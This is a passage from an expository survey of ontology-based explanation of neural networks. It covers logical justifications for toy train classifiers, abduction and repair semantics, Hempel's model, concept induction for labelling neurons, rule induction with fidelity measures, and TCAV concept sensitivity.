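Researchers still use black-box methods to find justifications. In *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues ran one with the ELK reasoner on 41 ontologies of up to 10,000 axioms. Finding a justification and comparing it with a second case took 0.4 seconds on average and 3.9 seconds at most, which is fast enough for the toy trains.

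### Several justifications

The number of justifications can grow exponentially. Horridge gives an example with four axioms per stage:

Aᵢ₋₁ ⊑ Bᵢ, Aᵢ₋₁ ⊑ Cᵢ, Bᵢ ⊑ Aᵢ, Cᵢ ⊑ Aᵢ

Each stage has one route through B and another through C, so n stages give 2ⁿ justifications for A₀ ⊑ Aₙ. Ten stages need only 40 axioms but give 1,024 justifications. Real ontologies usually give fewer, but Horridge found one entailment with more than 800. When a full list would be too long, the algorithms in *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) can find the axioms that occur in every justification, or in at least one, without first listing the justifications. For i₂, only the type B axiom occurs in both justifications.

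An ontology engineer can treat all the justifications as equally good, since each shows something that the ontology implies. But someone asking about the type B network needs to know what the network responded to, which may be the circle in the long wagon, the freight, both or neither. There is no logical reason to prefer one justification over the other. The shortest one is convenient for the reader, but it is no more likely to match what the network did.

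Mahmood and colleagues narrow the choice by asking a more specific question, "why this rather than that?" In their example, a company hires Alice, who is qualified and publishes in machine learning, but not Bob, who is qualified and publishes in pure mathematics. A full justification for hiring Alice includes her qualification, but an answer to "why Alice rather than Bob?" needs only the difference between them, which is that she publishes in machine learning. Similarly, if i₁ is type B and another long train is not, the useful part of the justification for i₁ is that it is a freight train.

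### No justification

Sometimes the output does not follow at all. Suppose the type B network outputs "yes", and the detectors report that the train is long and is not a passenger train, but nobody has trained a detector for freight trains. The facts are then insufficient. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest abduction for such cases, which means adding the fewest observations that would make the output follow. Formally, a hypothesis is a minimal set of facts H such that

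- T ∪ A ∪ A′ ∪ H ⊨ φ
- T ∪ A ∪ A′ ∪ H ⊭ ⊥

The obvious hypothesis here is FreightTrain(i), but LongFreightTrain(i) and TypeB(i) itself also work. *Why Not?* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2023) describes Evee, a set of Protégé plug-ins for explaining missing conclusions. The user can forbid certain names to rule out hypotheses that merely repeat the conclusion. For a missing general axiom, Evee can also draw a counterexample, such as a "spicy American" pizza that satisfies every axiom in the ontology without being a spicy pizza.

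Abduction is risky for neural networks because it can justify their mistakes. A program proposes FreightTrain(i) because the output would then follow, even though no detector has found a freight train. If the network was wrong about the picture, abduction will supply a false hypothesis that supports the mistake. Someone has to check the hypothesis against the picture, or train the missing detector, before it can count as a reason.

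Abduction also fails if the missing detector is added and outputs "no". The facts are then LongTrain(i), ¬PassengerTrain(i) and ¬FreightTrain(i). Together with the axioms, they entail ¬TypeB(i), so every hypothesis that yields TypeB(i) causes a contradiction. With yes/no detectors for all three concepts, this happens whenever a type B output has no justification, because each of the two ways to derive type B fails only if a detector has output "no" for a concept it requires. Either the main network or a detector must then be wrong about the picture. This error is useful to know about, so it is better not to hide it with an automatic repair.

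### Contradictory facts

The detectors' outputs can also contradict each other. Suppose the detectors on the type A network indicate both an empty train and a freight wagon, and the ontology states that a freight wagon is neither empty nor a locomotive. No model satisfies all these statements together, so every statement follows from them, including both TypeA(i) and ¬TypeA(i). The contradictory premises also meet the formal definition of a justification for each of these conclusions, so a program must check for consistency before it looks for justifications.

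For this case, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest belief revision, which here means removing as few observations as possible to restore consistency. There is often more than one way to do this. A "repair" is a consistent subset of the original facts to which no discarded fact can be added back without causing a contradiction. A conclusion can be required to follow from at least one repair, from every repair, or from the facts that all repairs share. In *Why not?*, Haak, Koopmann and colleagues (2025) work with the first two options and describe the third.

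*ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much the choice matters. A patient's glucose monitor gives a high reading and a finger-stick test gives a low one, but the ontology rules out a level that is both. Either a high or a low level means a glycemic crisis. One repair keeps the high reading and the other keeps the low one.

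| Conclusion | Follows from some repair | Follows from every repair | Follows from the shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level is high | Yes | No | No |
| The patient is in a glycemic crisis | Yes | Yes | No |
| The patient has a glucose level | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It seems sensible to require at least that a conclusion hold in every repair before using it to justify a network's output. Otherwise the justification could rest entirely on one detector's mistake. One could also use the detectors' known accuracies to decide which finding to drop. On the type A network, the better one to drop is the freight wagon, because its detector is the less accurate of the two. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite left all these remedies outside the scope of their paper.

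### The test on the toy trains

They tested how often the basic method works. For each main network, they took 1,000 pictures of trains of the type it had learned to identify, ran the reduced mapping networks from the Input Reduce experiment, and computed justifications for the outputs. They called a justification correct if it used only concepts that the mapping networks had identified correctly.

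| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

At least one correct justification was available for 96.3% of the type B pictures and for more than 99% of the others. But a user cannot tell which justifications are correct. For about one type A picture in seven, a program that picked a justification at random might show a false one.

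These are good results for facts read out of a network trained without the ontology, although the pictures make the test easier than it looks. Every train belonged to the target class, so a detector that outputs "yes" too often would hardly score worse. For example, a detector that output "war train" for every picture would be right about every type A train except the empty ones, which are rare. The test also did not cover justifications for "no" outputs, which need reliable negative facts. For example, deriving ¬TypeB(i) requires ¬PassengerTrain(i) and either ¬LongTrain(i) or ¬FreightTrain(i).

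The most important omission is the network's false alarms, when it outputs "type B" for a train of another type. True facts and true axioms can't entail a false conclusion, so such an output has no correct justification. If the detectors are accurate, the method should find no justification, which would be a useful warning of an error. If the detectors partly depend on the main network's classification, they may repeat its mistake, and the method may then justify a wrong answer. The test cannot show which of these happens more often.

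A reasoner could also get a perfect score simply by using the dataset's own labels, which record whether each train is a passenger train, a long train or a freight train. It would find only correct justifications for all 1,000 type B pictures without examining the network's internals.

### Hempel's model and the flagpole

The main objection is that a justification need not depend on how the network reached its answer. Suppose the axioms are sound, the available facts are true, and together they are enough to show that any member of a class belongs to it. Then every correct "yes" from any network has a justification, because the facts and axioms entail the output and the removal procedure reduces them to a minimal set. Two networks that work in different ways could therefore get the same justification.

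A logical justification has the same form as an explanation in the deductive-nomological model, in which an event is explained by deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. In a justification, axioms serve as the laws and detected facts as the conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion of scientific explanation begins with this model, and Carl Hempel gave its most detailed and influential statement.

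The best-known counterexample concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length

s = h / tan θ

One can deduce an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect, but an effect doesn't explain its cause. For example, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres when the sun is at 30 degrees, and the pole's height and the sun's angle explain the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height h from the shadow's length s and the sun's angle θ, using h = s · tan θ. This deduction is equally valid and its premises are equally true, but the pole is 10 metres tall because somebody built it that way, not because of its shadow.

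The train axioms also work in both directions. A reasoner can deduce FreightTrain(i₁) from TypeB(i₁) and ¬PassengerTrain(i₁) as rigorously as it deduced TypeB(i₁) in the other direction. This matters in practice if a detector has inferred its concept from activations that already reflect the main network's answer. The justification would then derive the answer from one of the answer's effects, like deriving a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow.

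Another counterexample, from Henry Kyburg, concerns relevance. Somebody casts a hex on a teaspoon of salt and puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the salt dissolves. The deduction is valid, but the hex is irrelevant. Minimality doesn't remove it. If the ontology has one axiom about hexed salt and another about salt in general, each gives its own justification. The first still includes the fact that the salt is hexed, because the axiom about hexed salt doesn't apply without it.

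TypeB(i₁) is a statement about a train, but the question is why a network produced an output. Deducing the output also requires a law about the network, such as "this network outputs 'yes' for type B trains". The network's accuracy of about 99% makes this law roughly true, but the same law would hold for any other equally accurate network.

*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) applied Hempel's model to nine papers that link networks' internal representations to human concepts. It concluded that the deductive part was missing, because a network learns from data and labels without a theory that relates the concepts. An ontology supplies such a theory, but the theory describes trains rather than the network. The alternative is to learn rules from the network's own behaviour, so that they at least describe the network.

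### Facts from the network's own activations

The facts in these justifications come from detectors applied to the main network's activations, not from labels or from a person looking at the picture. If the network had discarded all information about freight, the freight detector would have failed, as the one for open roofs did, and the justification would not have been available. So a justification from detected facts carries some information about the network that a justification from labels lacks.

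This reply has some merit, but it shows only that the information was present. Networks can retain information they don't use, as the verb tense experiments showed. Finding out whether the output depends on the concept requires an intervention test, in which researchers change the activations and observe the output.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite write that their justifications do not necessarily represent how the networks reach their outputs, and call them "plausible and understandable justifications for how they might have achieved their results". They compare the process to people who make a choice and only work out a rationale when someone asks for one. The comparison is candid but not entirely reassuring, since people can sincerely offer such a rationale and still be wrong.

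### A different ontology gives different reasons

The justification also depends on who wrote the ontology. For the same picture, network and activations, an ontology of lines and circles would give a different justification from one of wagons and cargo. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite defend this with an analogy to geometry. A person may understand a geometric phenomenon before learning any coordinate system, and later describe it in Cartesian or polar coordinates. The descriptions differ, and probably neither matches the person's original understanding, but both are meaningful.

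The analogy works when two ontologies are translations of each other. A circle of radius 5 around the origin is x² + y² = 25 in Cartesian coordinates and r = 5 in polar coordinates, and either equation follows from the other. Two ontologies may not be related this way. One may contain a concept that the other cannot express, and experts may disagree about the axioms.

A missing concept is the more serious problem, because a justification can only use concepts in the ontology. For example, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays might rely heavily on the type of scanner, because one hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular machine. A medical ontology would have concepts for fluid and inflammation but probably none for scanners. If the detectors found fluid and inflammation in the activations, every justification would make medical sense but would have to leave out the scanner.

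## Learning labels and rules from the network's behaviour

An analyst has to think of something like the scanner before training a detector for it. Researchers have tried to rely less on the analyst's foresight by starting from the network's behaviour. In concept induction, a program takes the inputs that strongly activate a neuron and searches a large ontology for a description that fits them. In rule induction, a program takes concepts that mapping networks already detect and searches for a rule that links them to the main network's outputs. Both methods produce a logical expression that fits a set of examples, and usually more than one expression fits.

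### The concept induction task

A concept induction program needs an ontology K, a set P of positive examples and a set N of negative examples. It searches for a class expression E, which is a description built from the ontology's names with signs such as ⊓ and ∃, that meets two conditions:

- K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P
- K ⊭ E(q) for every q in N

Suppose a neuron activates strongly for trains t₁ and t₂ and hardly at all for t₃. The ontology records that t₁ has a long passenger car, that t₂ has a short passenger car and a freight wagon, and that t₃ has a short freight wagon. Then ∃has.PassengerCar is a solution, because it follows from the ontology for t₁ and t₂ but not for t₃. ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊔ LongWagon) is also a solution, and these three trains are not enough to determine which concept describes the neuron better.

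The condition on negative examples requires only that E(q) does not follow, so t₃ could have a passenger car that nobody recorded. If the annotators often left out some kind of object, the program may learn that pattern of omissions as well as the neuron's behaviour.

Perfect separation is rare in practice, so programs also return approximate solutions with a score. One such score is coverage:

coverage(E) = (positives for which E follows + negatives for which E does not follow) / all examples

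Coverage here is ordinary accuracy, and it can mislead when one set is much larger than the other. With 10 positive and 190 negative examples, an expression that covers no examples has a coverage of 190/200 = 0.95.

### A faster search

DL-Learner is the established program for this task. It produces variations on a candidate expression, keeps the ones that fit the examples best, and repeats. It calls a reasoner to test each candidate, which is slow with a large ontology. When researchers first applied it to networks that classify photographs, a single run could take over two hours, and they needed thousands of runs.

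Sarker and Hitzler (2018), in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, proposed a heuristic called ECII (pronounced "easy") that calls the reasoner only once:

1. Generate a limited number of compound expressions, by default with at most three uses of ⊓ and three of ∃, and give each one a name in the ontology.
2. Call the reasoner to work out which individuals belong to which named concepts, and store the result.
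3. Assemble small pieces of the form B ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Dₖ), such as "a wagon that is neither empty nor long", and keep the 50 most accurate.
4. Join up to three pieces with "or", keep the best of the results, and use them to describe whole examples, as in "a train that has a wagon of this kind".
5. Score every candidate against the stored memberships, and prefer the shorter of two that score equally.

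The scoring is fast because it only compares sets. It is also approximate, because it treats an individual with no stored membership in D as not being a D. A full reasoner would not draw that conclusion, so ECII's score can be higher than the accuracy a full reasoner computes.

| Test | Axioms | DL-Learner: time | DL-Learner: accuracy | ECII: time | ECII: accuracy by its own score | ECII: accuracy by a full reasoner |
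|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski's trains | 273 | 0.01 s | 1.000 | 0.05 s | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Moral reasoning | 4,666 | 0.1 s | 1.000 | 5.5 s | 1.000 | 0.785 |
| Photographs, small | 4,714 | 577 s | 0.926 | 2 s | 0.744 | 0.416 |
| Photographs, medium | 7,300 | 983 s | 1.000 | 21 s | 0.846 | 0.673 |
| Photographs, large | 12,193 | 4,500 s (limit) | 0.375 | 51 s | 0.930 | 0.937 |

DL-Learner is the better program when it has time to finish. On the moral reasoning test, it found that the single concept "guilty" separates the examples perfectly, whereas one of ECII's answers was "plan not known, or not careful, or guilty". On the large set of photographs, however, DL-Learner ran for 75 minutes and returned "contains something", which is true of every picture. Sarker and Hitzler present ECII as trading accuracy for speed, and the results in the table support this, although the 0.416 reflects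 a large loss of accuracy.

### Naming neurons in a scene classifier

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, used ECII to label single neurons. They studied the 64 neurons in the dense layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens, highways and streets. The network classified about 86% of the validation photographs correctly. The photographs come from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have annotated the objects in each photograph, but the network was not given these annotations.

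For the ontology they used a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia. It contains only statements that one class is part of a broader one, with nothing about what streets or kitchens usually contain. For neuron 1, the procedure went like this:

1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and record the neuron's activation for each. The highest was 10.90.
2. Take the photographs that reach at least 80% of the maximum (8.72) as positive examples and those at or below 20% (2.18) as negative examples. Ignore the rest.
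3. Link each photograph to the Wikipedia classes whose names exactly match its marked objects.
4. Run ECII and take the expression with the highest coverage. For neuron 1 this was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994.

Coverage was above 0.96 for every neuron that activated at all, so it couldn't be used to tell good labels from bad ones. Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on new pictures. For neuron 1, labelled "crosswalk", they searched Google Images for that word and ran 186 of the results through the network. The neuron activated for 165 of them (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the pictures found by searching for other neurons' labels. They counted a label as confirmed if the neuron activated for at least 80% of the pictures found by searching for that label, regardless of how often it activated for others.

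Of the 50 neurons that ever activated, 20 passed. Some of the others failed badly. ECII had labelled neuron 20 "fire hydrant" with a coverage of 0.990, but only 5.7% of the fire hydrant pictures activated it. ECII had labelled neuron 60 "paper towels and jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but no pictures of paper towels and jars activated it. With 2 million classes to choose from, a program can nearly always find some combination of objects that fits the few photographs with strong activations. The method is valuable because it tests the labels on new pictures.

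The confirmation test is weaker than described. Dalal and colleagues write that a picture activates a neuron when it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, but their averages are too low for this. In a second test, 91% of 47 further crosswalk pictures reportedly activated neuron 1. Each of those would need an activation of at least 8.72, yet the mean was 4.17. The percentages fit a much lower threshold, probably any activation above zero. A confirmed label therefore means roughly that the neuron activates at least slightly for most pictures of that kind. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), activated for 95.5% of the pictures matching its label and 85.0% of the others.

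The second test is more informative because it compares the sizes of the activations. For each confirmed label, the researchers ranked all the held-back pictures by activation and used a Mann-Whitney U test to check whether pictures that matched the label tended to rank above the rest. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed. The exception was "building", with a mean activation of 2.08 for buildings and 1.81 for everything else.

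Even a label that passes easily can be too narrow. Pictures without a crosswalk that activated neuron 1 often showed other parts of a road, and several showed bushes. ECII's third-ranked label for the neuron was "bushes", and 48% of bush pictures activated it. Neuron 1 may respond to streets in general rather than to crosswalks specifically. Testing it on crosswalk pictures from a search engine can't show which, because nearly all of those pictures show streets.

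### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied two other labelling methods to the same neurons. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to choose a label from 20,000 common English words, and doesn't need objects to be marked in the images. For the second, the researchers gave GPT-4, a language model, lists of the objects in the positive and negative photographs and asked which kinds of object or scene set the positive ones apart.

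These are the labels for five of the neurons. The first percentage is the share of the label's own pictures that activated the neuron, and the second is the share that activated it among pictures found with the same method's other labels.

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosswalk: 88.7%, 28.9% | Restaurants: 32.1%, 33.9% | Street scene: 92.1%, 29.9% |
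| 20 | Fire hydrant: 5.7%, 13.2% | Buildings: 13.7%, 19.6% | Street scene: 68.9%, 14.3% |
| 41 | Open fireplace and coffee table: 88.5%, 16.4% | Bedroom: 65.0%, 34.4% | Living room: 95.1%, 41.6% |
| 43 | Central reservation: 95.5%, 85.0% | Highways: 100.0%, 61.9% | Outdoor urban scene: 91.4%, 57.9% |
| 49 | Footboard and chain: 88.9%, 66.7% | Bedroom: 95.5%, 55.9% | Bedroom: 95.8%, 36.1% |

GPT-4 had confirmed labels for 27 neurons, concept induction for 20 and CLIP-Dissect for 8. Dalal and colleagues nevertheless rank concept induction first because it produced the greatest variety. They report that 19 distinct labels passed the statistical test for concept induction, 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 12 for GPT-4. Their own results give 18, 5 and 14. Concept induction has 18 because two neurons share the label "skyscraper", and GPT-4 has 14 because the two labels that failed for one neuron also passed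 for another.

The best method depends on what the labels are for. Most of GPT-4's labels are kinds of scene, and many repeat the categories that the network was trained to output. "Bedroom" is probably a better description of neuron 49 than "footboard and chain", but it is useless as a reason for the output "bedroom". An object such as a crosswalk or a coffee table can at least serve as a premise. Concept induction has this advantage because the researchers linked the photographs to Wikipedia only through the objects in them, not the scene names.

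The researchers also trained a detector for every proposed concept on the activations of all 64 neurons. The linear detectors averaged 91.5% accuracy for concept induction's 69 concepts, 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's 22 and 87.6% for GPT-4's 21. Dalal and colleagues point out that concept induction's best 22 concepts average 96.0%, but this comparison is unfair because it sets the best third of one list against the whole of another.

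The detector for fire hydrants was 92.5% accurate, although the neuron labelled "fire hydrant" hardly ever activated for one. The layer therefore contains information that distinguishes pictures of fire hydrants, but in some combination of other neurons. A method that labels one neuron at a time will miss concepts like this. Dalal and colleagues left combinations of neurons to later work.

### Edges and textures in farm pictures

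Concept induction can only use the vocabulary it is given, and object names poorly describe a neuron that responds to a texture. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replaced object names with measurements. They studied networks that recognise crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases, using five datasets and four network designs. Earlier work had shown that such networks can often classify a photograph from a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, usually just background. On one two-class dataset, the networks classified about 91% of the patches correctly, partly because the classes were unequal in size.

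The researchers cut five patches from each photograph, four from the corners and one from the centre. They described each patch with 338 measurements of its edges, textures, brightness and shapes, divided the range of each measurement into intervals, and made every interval a concept in an ontology. An induced expression is a condition such as a certain texture measurement lying between 0.105 and 0.150. They used DL-Learner with a limit of 60 seconds per run. They took the positive and negative patches from 70% of the data, using the same 80% and 20% thresholds as before.

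They tested the expressions on the other 30%. A pair of a neuron and a family of measurements counted as validated only if patches that satisfied the expression had significantly higher activations (p < 0.05) and the difference was large enough. They measured its size with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a > b) − P(a < b)

where a is the neuron's activation for a random patch that satisfies the expression and b is its activation for a random patch that does not. The threshold was 0.33, which means that, without ties, a is larger about two times in three.

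The analysis began with 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. DL-Learner found an expression for 77,027 of them. Of these, 48,013 were testable, and 13,164 of those (27.4%) passed. If the expressions had nothing to do with the activations, only about 5% would be significant by chance, which means many of these associations must be real. Even the validated expressions describe tendencies with many exceptions.

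The average validation rate was 40.2% in the middle layers, 26.9% in somewhat deeper ones and 12.0% in the deepest. Part of this fall comes from the study's design. The researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet to decide which measurements to try at which depth, so they tested the two most successful families, edges and one kind of texture filter, only in the middle layers. But the rate also fell within families tested at every depth. For a set of texture measures modelled on human perception, it went from 55.2% to 46.6% to 33.6%.

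Deeper layers tend to combine edges and textures into more abstract patterns, so measurements of edges and textures should fit them less well. This does not show that deep neurons are harder to interpret in general. The scene classifier's neurons were in a dense layer near the output, and object names worked as labels for a fair number of them. An ontology for labelling neurons probably needs a different vocabulary at each depth.

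The study also compared the labels with how much the networks relied on background. Sugarcane had the highest validation rate, 40.5%, with only moderate reliance on background patches. Cassava had the lowest, 19.2%, with high reliance. So researchers can learn little about what a network depends on from the number of neurons they can describe. Dalal and colleagues note that the associations do not establish which features influence the classifications.

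### Learning a rule for the output

Labelling a neuron does not by itself explain an output. In 2022, João Ferreira and three colleagues in Lisbon, including de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, looked for rules that connect neurons' labels to the network's outputs. They returned to the three train networks and asked what could be done without an ontology. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, presents the results, and Fulde's *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (2023) reviews the study in detail.

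The task has the same form as concept induction, with different examples. The background knowledge B consists of facts from mapping networks, and only from those with at least 90% accuracy. The positive examples are statements such as TypeB(i) for every picture i to which the main network answers "yes", and the negative examples are the same statements for pictures to which it answers "no". The program searches for a set of axioms H such that

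- B ∪ H ⊨ TypeB(i) for every "yes"
- B ∪ H ⊭ TypeB(i) for every "no"

The examples come from the network's answers, whether or not the answers are correct, so H is meant to describe the network and not the trains. Ferreira and colleagues used DL-Learner with a preference for short theories. They gave it 3,000 pictures and 11 detected concepts, and tested the result on another 1,000 pictures. Over 20 repetitions, these were the most common results:

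- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
- TypeB ≡ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain)
- TypeC ≡ MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain

The rules for types A and C are the definitions in the dataset's ontology, which the program had never received. The rule for type B has an odd extra condition, since a passenger train cannot be empty. Perhaps the condition corrects for pictures in which the passenger-train and empty-train detectors both gave positive results.

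Fidelity is the share of test pictures for which the rule, applied to the detectors' facts, gives the same answer as the main network. Ferreira and colleagues also measured it with other sets of concepts:

| Concepts available | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting, 11 concepts | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Six concepts about whole trains | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Ten concepts about wagons | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
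| Five insufficient concepts | 50.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% |

The rules about wagons can look unfamiliar and still be right. For type A, the program produced

(∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar)

If a train has a passenger car, the left bracket is satisfied and the right bracket requires a reinforced car, which makes it a war train. If it has no passenger car, the right bracket is satisfied and the left bracket rules out freight wagons, so every wagon is empty. These are the two ways to be type A. However, results with wagon concepts were less stable, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for type A.

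The five insufficient concepts concerned long freight trains, long wagons, passenger cars and the number of wagons. None of them covered reinforced cars, and the program's rule for type A was TypeA ≡ ⊤, which classifies everything as type A and is right half the time on a balanced test. Across 20 random sets of five concepts, average fidelity was 72.6%. A low score is therefore a useful sign that the vocabulary is missing something.

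Low fidelity can also mean that the detectors are inaccurate. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of labelled pictures for the mapping networks from 50 to 1,200, fidelity rose with the detectors' accuracy (correlation 0.82). Fulde doubts that the results would hold for real photographs, where detectors are usually less accurate. He adds that a network with thousands of output categories would need far too many labelled concepts.

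Some researchers extract a decision tree instead of axioms. Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, grows a tree by running existing and newly generated inputs through the network and choosing the questions that best separate its outputs. A 2020 extension called Trepan Reloaded links the questions to an ontology and favours general concepts over specific ones. This should make the tree easier to read, but when a general question and a specific one separate the outputs about equally well, the ontology, rather than the network's behaviour, determines which one appears in the tree.

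### High fidelity without a shared cause

Fidelity measures whether the rule and the network agree. Two yes/no answers to the same question differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. So if the network is wrong about a share e of the pictures and the rule is wrong about a share r, then

fidelity ≥ 1 − e − r

A rule that is always right about the trains has 99% fidelity to a network that is 99% accurate, however the network reaches its answers. The train networks are about that accurate, so the dataset's own definitions, applied to correct facts, would have about the same fidelity as the induced rules.

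A rule can be wrong about the trains and still agree with the network most of the time. Using the five insufficient concepts, the program produced the rule "has at least three wagons, or is a long freight train" for type B. This rule leaves out passengers, although half the definition of type B is about passenger trains. Its fidelity was still 92.5%, because trains with three or more wagons are usually type B in this dataset.

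The network's mistakes could in principle be more revealing than its correct answers. If a rule gives the same wrong answers as the network, the two are less likely to agree just because both are right about the trains. But the rule uses facts from detectors, which may have picked up the same mistakes from the network's classification.

Ferreira and colleagues built a test for cases in which two rules fit equally well. They added four traffic signals to the train pictures, one near each corner, and trained 50 networks to report whether any signal was on. In every picture with a signal on at the top, one was also on at the bottom, and the reverse. A network could therefore succeed by using only the top signals or only the bottom ones. These two rules fit the data perfectly:

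- On ≡ TopLeftOn ⊔ TopRightOn
- On ≡ BottomLeftOn ⊔ BottomRightOn

When the researchers took the facts from the dataset's labels, DL-Learner returned the rule about the bottom signals for all 50 networks. Nothing in the labels favours that rule, so the choice must come from the program. When they took the facts from mapping networks instead, the rule was about the top signals for 22% of the networks, the bottom signals for 42%, and some other combination for 36%.

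This is the best evidence in the study that detected facts add something. A network that does not use the top signals may discard information about them, so the detectors for those signals make more mistakes and rules that mention them fit less well. The induced rule then tends to rely on information the network has kept. But networks can keep information they do not use, as they did with verb tense, so the rule could still include the wrong pair of signals for some networks. The percentages alone cannot show how often that happened.

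A stricter definition of an explanation removes some of the slack in fidelity. Papi, in *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, adapts ontology-based data management, in which formal mappings connect a database to an ontology. Here a mapping connects a condition on an input's numbers to a concept, for instance

a₁(x) + a₂(x) ≤ 3 → Student(x)

where a₁ and a₂ are two attributes of the input x. An explanation for an input is a formula in the ontology's vocabulary that is certain to hold for that input, and every other input for which it is certain to hold must get the same classification. One exception is enough to reject it, whereas a rule with 99% fidelity can have many.

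Papi reports that checking whether an explanation meets this guarantee is coNP-complete, even with a simple ontology language and attributes that take finitely many values. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly. The project is at an early stage, and its published results concern the definitions and their complexity.

Whether the definition can separate the two traffic-signal rules depends on which inputs it covers. Both rules satisfy it for any network that always answers correctly if the inputs are only pictures like those in the dataset. If they also include pictures with a signal on at the top and none at the bottom, a network that uses only the bottom signals will answer "no" to them, so the rule about the top signals fails.

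## Testing whether the output depends on the concept

Intervening on the activations can often distinguish a concept that the network uses from one that merely accompanies its output, which detectors and rules can't do.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, a₁, is 1 when a train carries freight and 0 otherwise. The second, a₂, is 1 when the train is long and 0 otherwise. The rest of the network computes

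output = 4a₁ + 0 · a₂ − 2

and a positive result means "yes". If most freight trains in the pictures are long, a₂ agrees with the output most of the time, and a detector can read length from it perfectly. Changing a₂ still does nothing, whereas changing a₁ from 1 to 0 moves the output from 2 to −2. Here one can see this from the weights. In a network with several layers and millions of weights, it is usually easier to make the change and look.

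### Nudging the activations towards a concept

TCAV, the method for which Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, considers a very small change. Let z be a layer's activations for picture x, v the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and h(z) the number that the rest of the network computes for some class. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative of h along v:

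S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z) · v

The gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast the output rises with each activation. With a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{x in the class : S(x) > 0}| / |{x in the class}|

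If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.9. Kim and colleagues retrain the concept's vector many times and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They found that in widely used image classifiers "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras, but also that "female" was highly relevant to aprons.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. Four networks were trained, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. They were then tested on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, the networks had relied mostly on the image, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less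 reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the image. This is good evidence for TCAV because the scores were compared with the effect of actually changing the input. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, picked the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of level 2 had a fairly high score for level 1, and the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The aneurysms apparently influenced the grade without being a good medical reason for it.

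The TCAV score counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept that raises the output by a trivial amount in every picture scores 1. It can also miss a concept that matters a great deal. Suppose a network looks for pictures with exactly one of two concepts, a and b, by computing

h = a + b − 2ab

where each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The slope along a is 1 − 2b, which is +1 when b is absent and −1 when b is present. If half the pictures in the class contain only a and half only b, the TCAV score for a is 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) interprets a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. That is literally true here, but adding or removing a would change the answer for every picture.

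Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, criticise TCAV for relying on straight directions and slopes, and for measuring only correlation. The last criticism seems half right to me. The concept's direction does come from correlations in the example pictures, but the slope describes how the network's output would change if its activations were altered.

Their own method tests, more specifically, whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class. A concept is necessary if every picture the network puts in the class has the concept, and sufficient if the network puts every picture with the concept in the class. For type A, being a war train is sufficient but not necessary, which a single TCAV score can't show.

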